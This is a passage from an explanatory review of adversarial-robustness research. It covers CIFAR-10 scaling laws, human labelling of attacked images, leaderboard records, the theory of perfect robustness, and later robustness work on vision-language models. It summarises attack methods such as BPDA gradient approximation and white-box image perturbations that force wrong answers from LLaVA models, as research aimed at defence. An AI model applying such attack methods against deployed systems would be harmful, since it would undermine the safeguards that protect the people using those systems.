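Livermore's study extends this work to the standard CIFAR-10 limit and to viewers with unlimited time. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) provides some informal support from outside the laboratory. It describes showing a lecture audience two images attacked within 8/255. The audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly made the same mistakes as the network, seeing a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two selected images are only anecdotal evidence, but they came from a different kind of defence.

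When people see something other than the original object in an attacked image, they may be mistaken, or the attack may have changed what the image shows. Elsayed and colleagues could tell that their viewers were mistaken, because people with more time saw the original object. They warned that experiments without a time limit would need a better source of correct answers than human labels. Livermore's study had no such source. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the images both as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception" and as invalid data. If an attacked picture of a horse still counts as a horse, the network was wrong to call it a dog, but if it now counts as a dog, the network was right and the benchmark's label is wrong.

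### Whether robust networks see as people do

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that networks are closer to human-level performance than researchers had thought. This is reasonable as a claim about benchmark scores, since their network is 26 points short of a perfect score but at most 17 points short of their upper bound for people. But it doesn't follow that the network sees images as people do, because people still correctly identified most of the attacked images that fooled it.

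Other studies have found large differences between robust networks and people, mostly by testing images outside the benchmark's limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including Livermore's. For each class, they started from random noise and changed it until the network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to the class. They then measured how many independent ways the resulting images varied:

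$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

Real photographs of a class gave a value of about 10. An ordinary network gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so it confidently accepts a vast range of images that people wouldn't recognise. The most robust networks gave about 250, still far above the value for photographs. Most of the images looked like noise, though some of the robust networks' dogs, horses and deer were recognisable.

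This result doesn't contradict Livermore's scores, because the images started as noise rather than photographs, and the researchers didn't ask people to label them. But Salvatore and colleagues also write that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. Livermore's deceptive images are evidence against this for the most robust networks, and Fort, a co-author, had reported two counterexamples the year before.

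In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust classifiers' answers with those of 60 people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. People then chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

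None of the four classifiers agreed with people noticeably more often than the others. Their average agreement had to be 50%, because each human answer matched exactly one of the two competing classifiers. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

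Reznik and colleagues say their findings don't show a failure of robustness as the benchmark defines it, since adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images close to real photographs. The findings are compatible with Livermore's claim about scores, but they are evidence against the assumption that higher scores will bring networks closer to human vision in general.

The reverse assumption, that more human-like networks are more robust, also has weak support. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, an October 2025 workshop paper, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 ImageNet networks on 105 tests, many of which measure similarity to human or animal vision. Average scores on the brain and behaviour tests explained less than 10% of the differences in robustness. Some individual tests, especially those involving texture and shape, predicted robustness much better. The attacks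 changed pixel values by at most 1/255, and many of the networks had no adversarial training, so the study is weak evidence of how the most robust CIFAR-10 networks compare with people.

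## Later records, other scaling studies and follow-up work

The scaling laws forecast slow improvement. Under Approach 2, ten times the compute of Livermore's best network would raise robust accuracy by only about 2.4 points if image quality stayed the same. Results published since 2024 provide a first test of this forecast.

### Records since 2024

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Livermore's best network first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Two models have scored higher under AutoAttack. One, MeanSparse, is an add-on to Livermore's own network and lost its lead under a stronger attack. The other, a vision transformer from Jinan University in China, was not on the leaderboard.

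*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation at each activation function of an adversarially trained network. The operation suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average values. These variations matter little for accuracy on clean images, but attackers can exploit them. The change raised the AutoAttack score of Peng and colleagues' network from 71.07% to 72.08%, and a later version built on Livermore's network reached 75.28%.

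The same operation can also make an attack weaker than it looks. Where it sets a feature to its average, small changes to the image don't affect the output, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. BPDA avoids this by using a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients. Attacks with BPDA cut the two scores to 68.94% and 73.10%. Both are lower than the same networks' AutoAttack scores without the add-on, so the apparent gains probably came from weak attacks.

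A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and computes how they relate to one another, whereas a WideResNet slides small filters across the image. Transformers had done worse than WideResNets on small datasets because they need a lot of data. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues supplied that data with the 50 million synthetic images from Wang and colleagues' 2023 record. A small transformer scored 57% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs alone, and 74% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. Their largest network, with 302 million parameters, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack.

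| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore's best | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Livermore's best with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Transformer by Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | not listed |

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in this CIFAR-10 category of the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024. The leaderboard is missing the transformer result, so its lack of newer entries doesn't show that progress has stopped.

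Bunzel also compared robust models with the best ordinary classifiers, which label 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ten most robust networks averaged 93.65%, though part of the gap comes from differences in architecture.

### How the records compare with the forecast

The transformers improved at about the pace that Livermore's equations predict. The largest one used about 18 times as much training compute as the smaller baseline network and scored 3.66 points higher. For a WideResNet with the same starting score and the same increase in compute, Approach 2 predicts a gain of a little over three points. (This comparison and the estimates of relative compute below are rough calculations from the published figures.)

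The transformers did get more from a given amount of compute. Wu and colleagues trained the 85-million-parameter baseline transformer for as long as Wang and colleagues had trained their 267-million-parameter WideResNet, on the same synthetic images. The transformer scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet, and used just over half as much computation per image. Wu and colleagues also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, but it barely changed the score of a WideResNet.

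Their largest network took about 1.5 times as much compute as Livermore's best and beat it by 1.26 points. According to Approach 2, a WideResNet would need about three times as much compute to make the same gain.

This only partly tests the forecast, because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their constants to WideResNets. Transformers might approach the same ceiling with less compute, or they might have a lower irreducible loss and therefore a higher ceiling. One strong result fits either explanation, so researchers would need to train transformers of many sizes on many amounts of data, as the Livermore team did with WideResNets, to tell them apart. A score of 75% is also below the lowest ceiling implied by Livermore's equations, about 79%, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that a ceiling exists.

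### Other scaling studies

Bartoldson and colleagues say in their abstract that they developed the first scaling laws for adversarial training. But Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had published a scaling law for adversarial training four months earlier, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Bartoldson and colleagues describe that study as smaller and concurrent. Kailkhura co-wrote both papers.

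Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained some networks with a million synthetic images and others with none. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 intervals, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha}$$

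The fitted α was 0.01, and the equation explained about three-quarters of the variation in the best scores (R² = 0.76). With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise the study's best score from 60.1% to 61.5%. Both this study and Livermore's therefore forecast slow progress. Unlike Livermore's, this equation has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%, although if α is exactly 0.01, that would take about 22 further tenfold increases in compute.

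The power law also fails to predict the effect of better data. One of the 320 networks, which had 267 million parameters and was trained with a million synthetic images, scored 59.92%. Wang and colleagues trained a network of the same size for five times as long with 50 million better images. The power law predicts about 61% for that increase in compute, but their network scored 70.69%. Livermore's laws can account for such differences because they treat the amount and quality of data separately from compute.

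The 59.92% score came from an attempt to reproduce a published result of 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code and settings but couldn't match the published result. They suggest that some methods may depend on small details of the training setup. If so, scaling laws fitted to one team's runs may not accurately predict another team's results.

An even earlier paper had covered adversarial robustness as one of many examples. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general equation for how performance y changes with a single quantity x, such as model size. The curve's slope can change any number of times, and with one change the equation is:

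$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{k}\,\big(1+(x/d)^{1/f}\big)^{cf}}$$

Here a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, and b and k set the height and slope of the first part of the curve. The factor in brackets produces the change of slope, which the researchers call a break. In this factor, d sets where the break happens, c sets its size, and f sets how gradual it is. Without the factor, the equation is an ordinary power law plus a constant, the same form as Approach 2 when only model size or only data varies.

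These two papers weaken the broad claim in Livermore's abstract. The narrower claim in the appendix is that Livermore's scaling laws are the first for CIFAR-10 robustness to account for the quality of synthetic data. Neither earlier study accounted for it.

Caballero and colleagues also compared how well different equations extrapolate on a set of ordinary image-classification tasks. Their equation gave the best predictions for 69% of the tasks, and a power law plus a constant did so for 4%. This is another reason for caution about Livermore's extrapolation, which uses the simpler equation over a much longer range. Adding constants wouldn't necessarily make the extrapolation more reliable, though, because runs on one side of a break may show no sign of it.

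*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 existing models on ImageNet photographs. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were black-box, meaning they used no information about a model's weights. They included colour shifts, geometric patterns and changes of artistic style, with no limit on how much an image could be altered. The paper measured how often an attack made a model mislabel an image it had previously classified correctly.

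| Tenfold increase in | Change in attack success, fitted separately | Change in attack success, fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | −3.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Model size | −13.4 points | −12.5 points |

The effect of data nearly disappears in the joint fit because models with more training data also tended to be larger. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

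This is consistent with Livermore's emphasis on quality, but the 36 models also differed in architecture and training method, so the study can't isolate the effect of data as Livermore's controlled runs could. It also used black-box attacks, which provide little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who knows their weights.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models were not consistently more robust without safety training. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute. Attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their compute, though the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew.

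### Whether perfect robustness is possible

According to the Livermore abstract, the scaling laws predict that perfect robustness is impossible. But a theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) guarantees that a perfectly robust classifier exists if images of different classes are far enough apart. For CIFAR-10, it is enough that any two images from different classes, such as a horse and a dog, differ by more than 16 steps in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values.

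The classifier then gives each attacked image the label of the nearest possible unaltered picture, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one number. An attacker can move a horse picture by at most 8 steps, which leaves it more than 8 steps from every dog, so the classifier still labels it a horse. The theorem covers two classes, but the same reasoning works for ten.

The CIFAR-10 test photographs almost certainly meet this condition, since two different photographs rarely match to within 16 steps at every pixel. A program that had memorised the test photographs and their labels could therefore score 100% despite the perturbation limit.

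Learning such a classifier from training data is much harder, because the theorem's classifier uses the distance to every possible picture of each class, while a network learns from a limited sample. A new photograph of a horse may be closer in this distance to a training photograph of a truck than to any of a horse. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

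A perfect score could also conflict with what people see. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that most people see a dog, the memorising program would still answer "horse", and the benchmark would count that as correct.

The deceptive images also cast doubt on whether the theorem's condition holds beyond the test set. If a real photograph of a dog looked exactly like the attacked horse, it would be within 8 steps of the original horse. An attacker could then turn one into the other, so no classifier could label both correctly under attack. The Livermore experiments can't show whether such pairs exist.

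### The authors' later work

Bartoldson and Kailkhura later worked with Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie on *Double Visual Defense* (2025), applying adversarial training to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. According to *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), they used attacked images at two stages, first when training CLIP, the part of the model that processes images, on web-scale data, and then when training the model to follow instructions about images. The changes to the images were within 8/255 at both stages.

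The resulting model, Delta2-LLaVA, scored 61% on a standard question-answering test with attacked images. The ordinary LLaVA model scored 0%, and FARE-LLaVA, a version with lighter adversarial training, scored 23%.

McDonald and colleagues, including Bartoldson and Kailkhura, cite the 2024 study as evidence that scaling current adversarial training is highly inefficient. They tested whether extra computation while a model answers a question could add robustness. They hypothesized that it helps more when the attacked images resemble what the model saw in training, as they do after adversarial training.

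In one experiment, an attacker with full access to a model altered pictures to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The researchers added a written description of the object to the prompt and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. They repeated the description to increase the computation. With changes of up to 64/255, attacks on Delta2-LLaVA took an average of 25 steps without the description and 63 steps with five copies of it. For ordinary LLaVA, the average rose only from 6 to 7.

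An attack could make ordinary LLaVA call a football a cube with changes that looked like noise. To get the same answer from Delta2-LLaVA, the attack made the ball look more like a cube, much as attacks on Livermore's CIFAR-10 network could make a horse look like a dog.

A second experiment used 200 images that other researchers had attacked using a different set of models. The team compared the models' immediate answers with those they gave after describing the image in writing.

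| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues report a statistically significant benefit only for the two models with adversarial training. But ordinary LLaVA also improved, by 6.5 points, and with 200 images its smaller gain could be due to chance. Two much larger models without this training improved less, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B by 0.5 points and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B by 5. The experiment with repeated descriptions is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the difference between the models was much larger.

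### How other papers cite the study

Wu and colleagues treat Livermore's network as a competing record. They attribute its score mainly to more and better synthetic images, along with longer training and a slightly larger network, and expect the same images would improve their transformer. They left the network out of their main comparison because the Livermore team had tested only one dataset and one perturbation limit and hadn't yet released its images.

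Other researchers cite the paper for its forecast. Howe and colleagues cite it, along with a study by Debenedetti and colleagues, for the conclusion that scale alone is not a full solution in computer vision. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also mentions the human study, and states as fact that robustness levels off near 90% partly because some attacked images fool people too, although this link has not been tested.

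None of these papers repeats Livermore's training runs or its human study. Wu and colleagues come closest to direct criticism, complaining about the narrow range of tests.
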